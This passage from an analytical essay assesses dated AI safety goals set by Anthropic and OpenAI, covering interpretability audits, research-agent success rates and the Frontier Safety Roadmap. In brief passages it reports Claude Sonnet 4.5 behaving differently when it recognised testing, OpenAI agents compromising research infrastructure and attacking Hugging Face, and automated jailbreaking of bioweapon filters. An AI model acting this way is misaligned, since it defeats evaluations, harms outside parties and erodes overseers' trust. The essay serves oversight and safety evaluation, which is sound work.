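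The date is also unclear. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, so Anthropic had either 20 or 32 months from the essay's publication.

Amodei's forecast was much later than his goal. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The forecast may describe a higher standard than the goal, but the two sound very similar. He chose the earlier date because he feared that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to have no idea how they worked. The 2027 goal reflects when Anthropic thinks it might need the tools, so the forecast is a better guide to when Amodei expected to have them.

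### Evidence from audits, system cards and a rival laboratory

The best evidence in Amodei's essay comes from an experiment in which a "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw and several "blue teams" tried to find it. Multiple blue teams succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. Anthropic's March 2025 report on the experiment said that three of the four teams had found the flaw. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions. The experiment alone therefore doesn't show how much interpretability helped the successful teams and how much reading the training data did.

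The teams also knew there was a flaw to find, and they were looking for only one, in one model. A test of the 2027 goal would need many more flaws, because an auditor who catches only three flaws in four still has a 24 percent chance of catching five in a row. It would also help to have outsiders plant the flaws, include some models with none, and compare auditors who have interpretability tools with equally skilled auditors who don't.

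Anthropic now uses interpretability on the models it releases, as its system cards show. While testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found internal signals associated with the model recognizing that it was being tested. When they suppressed some of these signals, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Researchers might not have learned this from the model's answers alone, so it is a success for interpretability. But the 2027 goal depends equally on the problems researchers missed, which a system card can't describe.

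Google DeepMind's interpretability team had less success. In March 2025 it reported on whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests. The team compared them with linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to labelled examples to read one property from a model's internal activity. The probes worked better, including on unfamiliar kinds of request, and the team decided to put less effort into basic research on sparse autoencoders.

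That result is evidence against one technique, not against looking inside models, because a linear probe also reads a model's internal activity. But researchers need examples of what they are looking for to fit a probe. They have plenty of examples of harmful requests but can't have any of a kind of deception that nobody has discovered. Sparse autoencoders attracted so much interest partly because they might reveal concepts that researchers had not thought to look for.

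A deadline could also encourage Anthropic to misuse the tools it has. Like Leike, Amodei is wary of training a model directly on what the tools find. He compares interpretability to a hidden exam, and adds that consulting the tools too many times while developing a model also makes them a less reliable test, though more slowly. Suppose a flawed model has a 20 percent chance of passing a scan, and a company keeps changing the model until one version passes. If every version is still flawed and the results are independent, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of ten versions passes. A company that wanted to announce a clean scan by a certain date would have a strong incentive to keep trying.

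Amodei did not think the field was ready for a law requiring companies to scan their models, because it wasn't clear what companies should have to do. The same uncertainty affects his own goal. Anthropic has evidence that interpretability can find some important problems, which is more than it had a few years ago, but such evidence can't show whether interpretability finds most of them. Anthropic's later alignment goal, which also involved interpretability, had not resolved this question when the company retired the goal in October 2026.

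### OpenAI's intern and researcher

Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the company's two dates on a livestream on October 28, 2025. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025), Altman aimed to run the systems on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. He warned that "we may totally fail at this goal", but thought being open about it was in the public interest.

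The warning was a useful reminder that the dates were targets, but people still treated them as forecasts. The Information called them Pachocki's "very specific prediction". Altman also gave no odds, so a reader could reasonably have taken him to mean a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance of failure.

OpenAI's dates were more specific than its goals. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took the 2028 goal to mean an AI that could handle entire research projects on its own. When asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive, Altman replied that the term had become overloaded. He said the goal was to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 and "define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. He had reason to avoid the old term, because people have argued about general intelligence for years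 without agreeing on a test. But the new term helps only if OpenAI defines it before judging whether it has met the goal.

### How OpenAI judged the intern goal

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. If OpenAI had a stricter definition in October 2025, the announcement did not quote it.

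This definition sets no success rate, so a system that completed only one several-day task in ten could satisfy it. It also allows people to help the system, as they would a human intern. OpenAI wrote that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A task of a few days is several times longer, and OpenAI's discussion gave no figure for how often agents succeeded at one.

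Most of the other figures measure activity. By mid-August, OpenAI's AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour in its research organization. Before June, they had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher used over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users used over $7,000. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A day of agent work counts the same whether the agent succeeds or fails.

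OpenAI acknowledged these limits, noting that researchers were running more experiments partly because they had more compute, and that faster work on some tasks would turn others into bottlenecks. It also offered less direct evidence that is harder to dismiss. Several teams had held office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments, but attendance fell and one team stopped holding them. Researchers presumably asked people for help less often because the agents' advice was at least somewhat useful.

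The success rates are closer to the goal, but an AI system produced them by reading records of the agents' work and judging whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose agents clearly succeed at 40 tasks out of 100 and clearly fail at 20, and the outcomes of the other 40 are uncertain. The published rate would be 40 out of 60, or 67 percent, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent. The figures would be much easier to interpret if OpenAI published the share of tasks it excluded.

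On the available evidence, OpenAI probably met the goal as it defined it. But the definition was so loose that missing the September 2026 deadline would have been surprising, so meeting it is weak evidence that the company will meet the harder goal on time.

### Naam's reading of the data

Later in September, the writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* to argue that AI was not close to doing research by itself. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without human help only 86 percent of the time. By his estimate, they could succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and they did no better in July than over the first seven months of the year as a whole.

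Naam compared this with results from METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could complete 80 percent of coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam extrapolated from another index of AI capability and would have expected task lengths of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, two recent OpenAI models. These are 16 and 44 times the 15 minutes he found inside OpenAI.

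Naam acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the answer, while a researcher may give an agent a vague request and then change it. A researcher may also step in to save time even when the agent would have succeeded alone. But real research is full of vague requests, so the gap is still a good reason not to judge progress towards the 2028 goal by benchmarks.

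His 15-minute figure can also mislead readers about longer tasks. If a task of four to eight hours were a chain of 15-minute steps, each with an 86 percent chance of success, agents would complete only about 1 to 9 percent of them. OpenAI later estimated that agents completed 13 percent in March and 35 percent in October. Agents may notice and fix some of their mistakes, or researchers may give them long tasks that are easier than average. Either way, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so an 80 percent standard makes agents look much weaker than a 50 percent standard.

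Naam mainly argues against the idea that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and his argument doesn't depend on OpenAI having missed its intern goal. It applies more directly to the automated researcher, which would have to carry out many connected tasks over weeks or months. If people kept stepping in for that long, they would be doing much of the research themselves.

### The November figures

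OpenAI published new measurements on November 18, 2026, in a second report also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 percent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. These figures suggest faster progress than Naam saw in the data up to July.

Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that between August and October, agents succeeded at 69 percent of communication tasks and 43 percent of tasks building research infrastructure.

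OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). For example, if researchers gave agents only monitoring and coding tasks, and monitoring rose from 20 to 60 percent of the total, the overall success rate could rise from 36 to 57 percent even though the agents were no better at either. OpenAI could check for this by giving each new model the same set of tasks.

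According to the report, researchers who worked on the first and largest stage of training for GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea they identified. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released the same day as the report, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another said they had come up with the main idea themselves, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

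These recollections come from a few people, but they address the 2028 goal more directly than researchers' spending on agents does. An automated researcher has to choose promising questions as well as carry out instructions. Some staff complained that agents lacked "research taste" and produced sloppy work that people had to check closely. One researcher nevertheless had no confidence that people would remain better than agents at generating ideas for long.

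### The training pauses and the 2028 date

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents compromised its research infrastructure and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In a September post, it described the pause and repeated that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It paused training again later that month. OpenAI did not mention the 2028 date in the main findings of its November report.

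There is little sign that the interruptions slowed the work much. Agents' success rates were higher in October than in March, and OpenAI released a new model in November. A pause on one group of models can also leave most research running. In August OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra to more secure systems because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that the total dropped by about 2 percent.

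Still, the 2028 date may become harder to reconcile with OpenAI's views on safety. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, on the weekend the company announced its intern, Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely, and that it will slow or stop if it can't provide adequate safeguards. In November it added that readers should not take its reports as a sign that it intends to pursue full self-improvement.

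Anthropic would do no harm by meeting its interpretability goal a year early, but OpenAI could do a great deal of harm by building an automated researcher before it knows how to control one. OpenAI argues that such a system could also work on alignment, as its 2023 plan proposed, and on defences against dangerous AI. But it could declare the 2028 goal met with a system that nobody trusted. A delay could therefore be good news, and OpenAI should be able to announce one without presenting it as a failure.

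### Definitions, resources and judges

The table sets out the three goals as Amodei and OpenAI described them.

| | Interpretability | Research intern | AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | "By 2027" | September 2026 | March 2028 |
| Stated meaning | Interpretability can reliably detect most model problems | Can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled person a few days | Can advance deep learning and alignment research under human supervision |
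| Required success rate | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Resources | More investment, with no amount given | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs |
| Judge | Not named | OpenAI | Not named |

OpenAI defined the intern most precisely, but only its date was exact enough for an outsider to check. The emphasis of the researcher goal also seems to have changed. Harvey described a system that could handle whole projects autonomously, while OpenAI now describes one that works under human supervision. Supervision is a sensible safety requirement, but it could mean approving the project and reading the result, or correcting the agent every hour. An agent corrected that often would hardly be an automated researcher.

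Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and investing in start-ups, but he did not say how much money, staff or compute interpretability would get. OpenAI's figure of hundreds of thousands of GPUs sounds more definite, but it comes without dates and does not separate research on the goal from other uses. OpenAI has published more about the resources it actually uses. By October, its median researcher's daily use of agents had reached $2,400 at list prices. It has published nothing as detailed about the compute it promised to alignment in 2023. The November report says that documented work on safety and alignment, measured in weeks of staff time, rose by 77 percent between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area.

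OpenAI's announcement that it had built an intern shows no sign that anyone outside the company checked the claim. METR's work at Anthropic suggests one way to do better. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR used Anthropic's private data to study why the company's progress had sped up in late 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Readers still have to take much of this on trust, because METR relied on Anthropic's own measure of capability and on data it could not publish. But METR is not the company that set the goal, and it labeled its main number a guess.

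An outside judge would also have to decide what counts as an AI system working by itself. Naam notes that Anthropic reported AI collaborating on or leading more than 90 percent of its research and development tasks, but reported no cases of AI completing one autonomously. OpenAI reported that its agents complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. The companies' models are unlikely to differ that much, so the companies are probably using different definitions or counting different kinds of task.

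OpenAI thinks the law should require AI companies to track and publish their progress towards self-improving AI, and it has promised to keep reporting even without such a law. It could make the March 2028 goal testable now by stating how long a project the system must complete, how often it must succeed and how much human help it may receive. Outside researchers could then choose projects whose answers nobody has published and judge the results. They would also need to test whether the system reports its own failures honestly, because people who use it for alignment research will rely on those reports.

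## Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

In February 2026 Anthropic published eight dated safety goals, most of them far more modest than reliable interpretability or an automated AI researcher. By late November it had declared four complete and recorded none as missed. It was still working on three and had retired the only one about alignment.

The goals make up the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic introduced with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The July edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), calls for goals that are "ambitious but achievable", so they are not stretch goals in Sitkin's sense. Anthropic wanted them to protect work that can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. It stated its confidence in several of the goals. For example, it was "highly confident" that it would start some experimental security projects by April 2026,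 but had only "moderate confidence" that it could automate the search for weaknesses in its safeguards by January 2027. These labels are more useful than Altman's warning that OpenAI might totally fail, though percentages would have been better.

### Why Anthropic dropped its old requirements

Earlier versions of the policy required safeguards before a launch. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that the old policy also required the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep them safe, and that version 3 removed this requirement. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping would not help anyone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*.

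Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He supported the change mainly because he thought the old requirements had begun to distort safety work.

In his view they worked well when the target was within reach, as with Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological misuse. Researchers had to build filters, engineers had to run them cheaply in every product, and other staff had to handle complaints and requests for exemptions. The security requirements had more mixed results. They drew effort towards preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and perhaps away from many small fixes that would have done more good.

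The requirements for more capable models caused the main problems. People at Anthropic took them to mean protection against hackers working for governments, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that within about two years without a pause in development or an equally severe slowdown. Staff could pursue long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. The policy also put strong pressure on Anthropic to judge that a model had not crossed the next threshold, because the company would otherwise have to stop or slow down. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt this pressure.

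The bonus thresholds that Jensen criticized create a similar temptation. Anthropic's thresholds were also hard to apply. When it announced version 3, Anthropic said its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. However, Karnofsky was defending his own replacement for the old policy, and outsiders can't check how much the pressure affected any decision.

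He wanted goals that were ambitious, achievable and likely to stay worthwhile, and gave the example of a runner who does better chasing a personal best than a world record. The airline experiment partly supports him, since students with a nearly unreachable goal lost commitment to it. He expected embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to keep people working towards the goals, but he wasn't sure these would be enough.

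Zvi thought that Anthropic had replaced a set of commitments with a plan that readers had to take on trust. Anthropic promised to make strong arguments for safety in some circumstances, but would itself decide which arguments were strong. Nothing in the policy automatically held back a release. Zvi also worried that a company with no duty to pause would stop maintaining the ability to do so. He found even the ambitious goals too weak, because better monitoring and security would help against theft and sabotage but would not prepare anyone for AI systems that rapidly improved themselves and outwitted their developers.

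The policy still promises to delay in two cases. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing AI that can automate research, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until it at least matches them. But Zvi pointed out that neither promise covers what he considered the most likely case, a close race against a less careful company.

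Karnofsky and Zvi disagreed partly about whom the policy was for. Karnofsky cared most about getting useful safety work done inside the company, and realistic goals may well be better for that. Zvi wanted something outsiders could rely on even when it went against Anthropic's interests. Outsiders can't rely on a goal that the company can drop without a set penalty, even if it leads to a lot of safety work.

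### The goals and their outcomes

Anthropic keeps a change log on the roadmap page and stores old wordings in *Previous goals* (2026), so readers can follow each goal from start to finish. The table includes the original eight goals, two follow-up security goals from April, and two policy goals from October.

| Goal | Original date | Changes | Result by late November 2026 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
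| Start "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | None | Completed, with two projects | Anthropic |
| First phase of a mock secure research environment | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30 | "Broadly achieved", without matching physical security | Anthropic |
| Prototype of provable inference | September 30, 2026 | Renamed "inference verification" in October | Achieved | Anthropic |
| Report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | None | Completed March 29; no new dated goal | Anthropic |
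| Roadmap for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | None | Declared complete July 8 | Anthropic |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Reworded July 10 | Partly done; retired October 19 | Anthropic |
| Internal red-teaming | January 1, 2027 | None | Completed October 6, 2026 | Anthropic |
| Automated attack investigations | January 1, 2027 | None | In progress | – |
| Monitoring of internal AI development | January 1, 2027 | None | In progress | – |
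| Broad security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Two areas added in October | In progress | – |
| Proposal on embedded outside evaluators | December 15, 2026 | New in October | In progress | – |
| Framework on the pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | New in October | In progress | – |

### Moonshot security projects

Anthropic used "moonshot" for unconventional projects that might protect it from the world's best-resourced attackers. To meet the first deadline, Anthropic only had to choose and begin one to three of them, which explains its high confidence.

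One project was a small simulation of how Anthropic would work under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical protection. An inventory of the components it would need and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines were due on May 15. On May 5, Anthropic postponed them to September 30 because it wanted to spend the resources on broader security improvements, which it expected to do more good. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next year or two.

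In October Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had done more than compile the promised inventory. It had built prototype environments to measure how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, listed the controls it needed, and begun to put them into use. It had not focused on physical security, "in favor of other work", although it had described this as part of the project from the beginning. The archive's status line reads "Completed September 30, 2026", and only the update further down mentions the omission. Anthropic also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, so the project may have eased the doubts Anthropic had in May.

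The other project was to develop a way to prove that a model's output came from a particular set of weights, which would make it harder for an attacker to tamper with a model unnoticed. Anthropic built a prototype that works on its production systems. While building it, the company began signing all its internal model traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless glitch. Anthropic counted the goal as achieved and, in the same update, stopped calling the technique "provable inference" because that name suggested too narrow an approach.

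The goal was to sign outputs "reliably, provably", and a company can more easily claim success if it drops the word "provable" when it grades the work. A broader approach may still provide good security, but Anthropic would have to publish technical details for outsiders to judge whether the prototype met the original standard.

### A measurable goal for red-teaming

The red-teaming goal has the clearest result. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards. It wanted an internal method that could find jailbreaks in its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all of these people combined. Anthropic called this a research problem and said progress might be hard to predict, but it met the goal almost three months early.

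Anthropic compared its automated system with human entries in bounties it had run between April 20 and September 11. The goal was to get answers to the same eight questions past each of three generations of filters, which made 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

The 24 comparisons are not independent, because the same eight questions recur and a method that beats one generation of filters may beat the next. Luck is still an unlikely explanation. If the system and the best human were equally good, and each question were a single coin toss, the system would have a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight.

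The comparison is less convincing as a test of the humans' combined abilities. If bounty hunters found 30 weaknesses and the system found only ten, including a better answer to every question, it would beat the best entry each time but miss at least 20 weaknesses that the humans found. Anthropic judged that the system's findings were more substantial overall, the test it had set in February, but it had not yet published the fuller account it promised. Its summary also mentions only filters for biological weapons, although the goal covered chemical weapons too.

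Even with these gaps, this is a much better dated goal than OpenAI's research intern goal, because Anthropic chose a standard of comparison in advance and then reported a result that could have come out badly. Karnofsky could fairly cite it as an ambitious goal that was within reach.

### Data retention and policy

Some customers pay for Anthropic's models on the condition that the company keeps no record of how they use them. This protects confidential information but makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic promised an internal report on the problem by April 1 and sent it to company leaders three days early. Anthropic then had six weeks to publish a new goal or announce that it would not.

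On May 5, Anthropic chose not to set a public goal. A major project to improve data retention for some future models was already under way, and Anthropic thought other internal processes would keep it moving. That is a good reason if the only purpose of a public goal is to make sure the work gets done. But the roadmap was also meant to inform outsiders, who learned little on this subject except that a report existed.

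The policy goal was to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder", in which legal requirements grow stricter as AI becomes riskier. On July 8, a week after the deadline, Anthropic said its Advanced AI Framework met the goal. The log entry does not give the framework's publication date, so readers can't tell from it whether the framework was published late. Anthropic planned to set a replacement goal and took until October 19 to do so.

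Anthropic then set two goals. By December 15, it aims to propose how governments can help independent evaluators work inside AI companies with deeper access than they usually get. The other goal concerns the speed of AI development, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) described as extending the debate beyond the release of dangerous models. Anthropic will publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one. Because it can miss this goal only by publishing nothing, the goal is more a promise to report back than a target, though it does help keep the company from quietly dropping the subject.

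### The alignment goal due on October 1

Claude's Constitution is a public document that sets out the principles Anthropic hopes Claude will follow. The alignment goal was to make sure, more completely and systematically than before, that Claude's training and behaviour were in line with it.

Anthropic promised to keep the public text of the Constitution up to date with the one it used in training. It would also check a representative sample of training data and rewards (the signals that reinforce some behaviour over others) for egregious conflicts with the Constitution. It would assess how models behaved, and use interpretability to learn things that tests of behaviour alone would miss. It would also "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that its models were aligned. It expected to do this partly with model organisms, which researchers deliberately misalign to see whether their methods detect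 the problem. Anthropic had high confidence in the parts of the assessments that did not involve interpretability, and moderate confidence in the rest.

These are mostly promises to carry out procedures, so Anthropic could have kept all of them without making Claude any better aligned. Anthropic also had a long-term goal for results, which was that Claude should rarely commit egregious violations it could itself detect, unless someone had jailbroken it. This goal reasonably had no date, because a company can't schedule a scientific breakthrough the way it can schedule an audit. The alignment goal was therefore much easier than Amodei's goal of detecting most model problems by 2027.

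In February, Anthropic promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". On July 10, less than three months before the goal was due, it changed the wording so that the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new text, inside or outside the company. Suppose Anthropic revised its internal text on January 1 and deployed a model trained on it on May 1. The old wording would require publication by April 1, and the new wording by July 30.

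Anthropic called this a clarification but treated it as a larger change by putting the February version in the archive, which is meant for goals it has completed or "meaningfully modified". The new rule is sensible in one way, because a draft that never shapes a deployed model matters little to the public, but it also allows more time.

On October 19, 18 days after the due date, Anthropic reported that it had kept the Constitution current and public. Its automated assessment now measured how well models followed the document, and it published the result "for all assessed models", which excludes any model it did not assess. The goal had also covered internal models that do large-scale research on their own, which Anthropic could deploy temporarily before finishing an audit. Anthropic did not say in its summary whether it had audited all of those models within a reasonable time.

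It is similarly unclear whether Anthropic's use of interpretability in its system cards met the goal of revealing something that other methods did not. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably did, but a mention in a system card is not enough to show that the work on other models did.

Anthropic admitted to one shortfall. It had used model organisms to test its alignment arguments, "though not as extensively as we had intended". In February it had described its previous exercises as limited and said it would need more of them for the testing to count as thorough. By that standard, the testing was probably not thorough. Anthropic did not say how many tests it ran or why it ran fewer than planned.

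Anthropic ran the promised review of its training data, but stopped running it routinely because it found nothing that existing checks were not already catching. A later run on another sample also flagged nothing.

This is a reasonable argument for saving the effort, and Karnofsky had warned against safety measures that are burdensome and achieve little. How reassuring the result is depends on how much data Anthropic checked and how reliably the review caught violations. Suppose it examined 1,000 examples perfectly and found no new violations. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, because at that rate a sample of 1,000 would contain no violations about 5 percent of the time. In a set of ten million examples, that would be 30,000 violations. If the review caught only half of the violations it saw, the rate could be about twice as high. Anthropic's change log gave neither the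 amount of data checked nor the share of violations the review could catch.

Anthropic could measure the review's accuracy by planting known violations in the data, much as Leike wanted to plant bugs in code. If the review caught nearly all of them, finding nothing new would be reassuring. Otherwise, the existing checks and the new review might be missing the same violations, especially if both relied on Claude. The goal covered only conflicts that Claude could detect, so even a perfect result would not rule out subtler ones.

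Anthropic retired the goal without saying whether it had met it, and promised to publish more of its thinking about alignment goals. The company supplied most of the evidence needed to judge the result, and on that evidence "partly met" would have been a fair grade.

The October 19 roadmap has no dated alignment goal in its place, and Anthropic had not added another entry to the log by November 24. Anthropic still plans to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. The roadmap also lists what Anthropic expects to accomplish before AI can automate top research teams. That list still includes upholding the Constitution among the "goals listed above", although that goal no longer appears above.

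rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The roadmap page still gives a February assessment that the risk of catastrophic sabotage is very low. The August increase gives Anthropic more reason to publish an alignment goal, even though the estimated risk is still low.

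Anthropic may be right to think before choosing another alignment goal, because a poor one can take people's time away from better work. But it could at least have set a date for its decision. It gave itself six weeks to decide whether data retention needed a new goal, and alignment surely deserves a deadline too.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's change log is much better than what NCI's leaders did with their 2015 cancer goal, which they let fade. The log has 12 entries from April to October, and the archive preserves the original wordings. In the log, Anthropic also explains that a September 15 deadline for one security project, given in a spring roadmap, was a typo, which it corrected to September 30 in July. Without that explanation, someone comparing the two pages might have suspected another delay. Anthropic also volunteered facts that made it look worse, such as the missing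 physical security and the more limited testing of its alignment arguments.

The log is less helpful for judging Anthropic's reasons. Anthropic has pledged to try not to weaken goals just because it can't carry them out, but this is hard to check because a company can describe almost any unfinished work as a lower priority, often truthfully. When Anthropic delayed its secure research environment, it said other security work would do more good. To know whether Anthropic chose wisely or was making an excuse for a late project, an outsider would need to see the plans, staffing and results of both projects.

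Anthropic removes parts of the roadmap from the public version to protect its intellectual property and to avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees can read the full version, as can the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Internal access and these protections provide a real check, though staff may still hesitate to criticize a company in which they own shares, as Fortune's sources at OpenAI did.

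Anthropic's Risk Reports offer another check. The company publishes one every three to six months on the dangers of its models, and its policy requires each report to discuss changes to the roadmap and any goals the company missed. The February report had a section reviewing progress on the roadmap. The second report came out in mid-August, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. It should explain why Anthropic retired the alignment goal and whether the company considers any part of that goal a failure.

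Zvi had been sceptical of the Risk Reports but changed his mind after reading the second. He wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. This counts against the fear that companies will be candid only when rules force them to be. His assessment was conditional on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst, and readers cannot verify that from a company's own report.

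Anthropic's arrangements for outside review cover its Risk Reports, not the grades on its roadmap. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, then published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if a report both covers AI that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and omits important information from the public version. The Trust can ask for one sooner, but had not done so when The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* discussed the August report. A third party will also review Anthropic's compliance with the policy about once a year, but will check only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked. This reviewer could confirm that Anthropic announced the end of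 the alignment goal, but might not assess whether the testing had been thorough enough.

People who already have access could help Anthropic close part of this gap. The Trust can read the unredacted roadmap, and it contributed a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's assessment of its own progress. The Trust could write a similar note each time Anthropic completes, postpones or retires a roadmap goal, saying whether it agrees with Anthropic's account. For technical goals such as red-teaming, the Trust could ask an outside laboratory to repeat a few of the comparisons.
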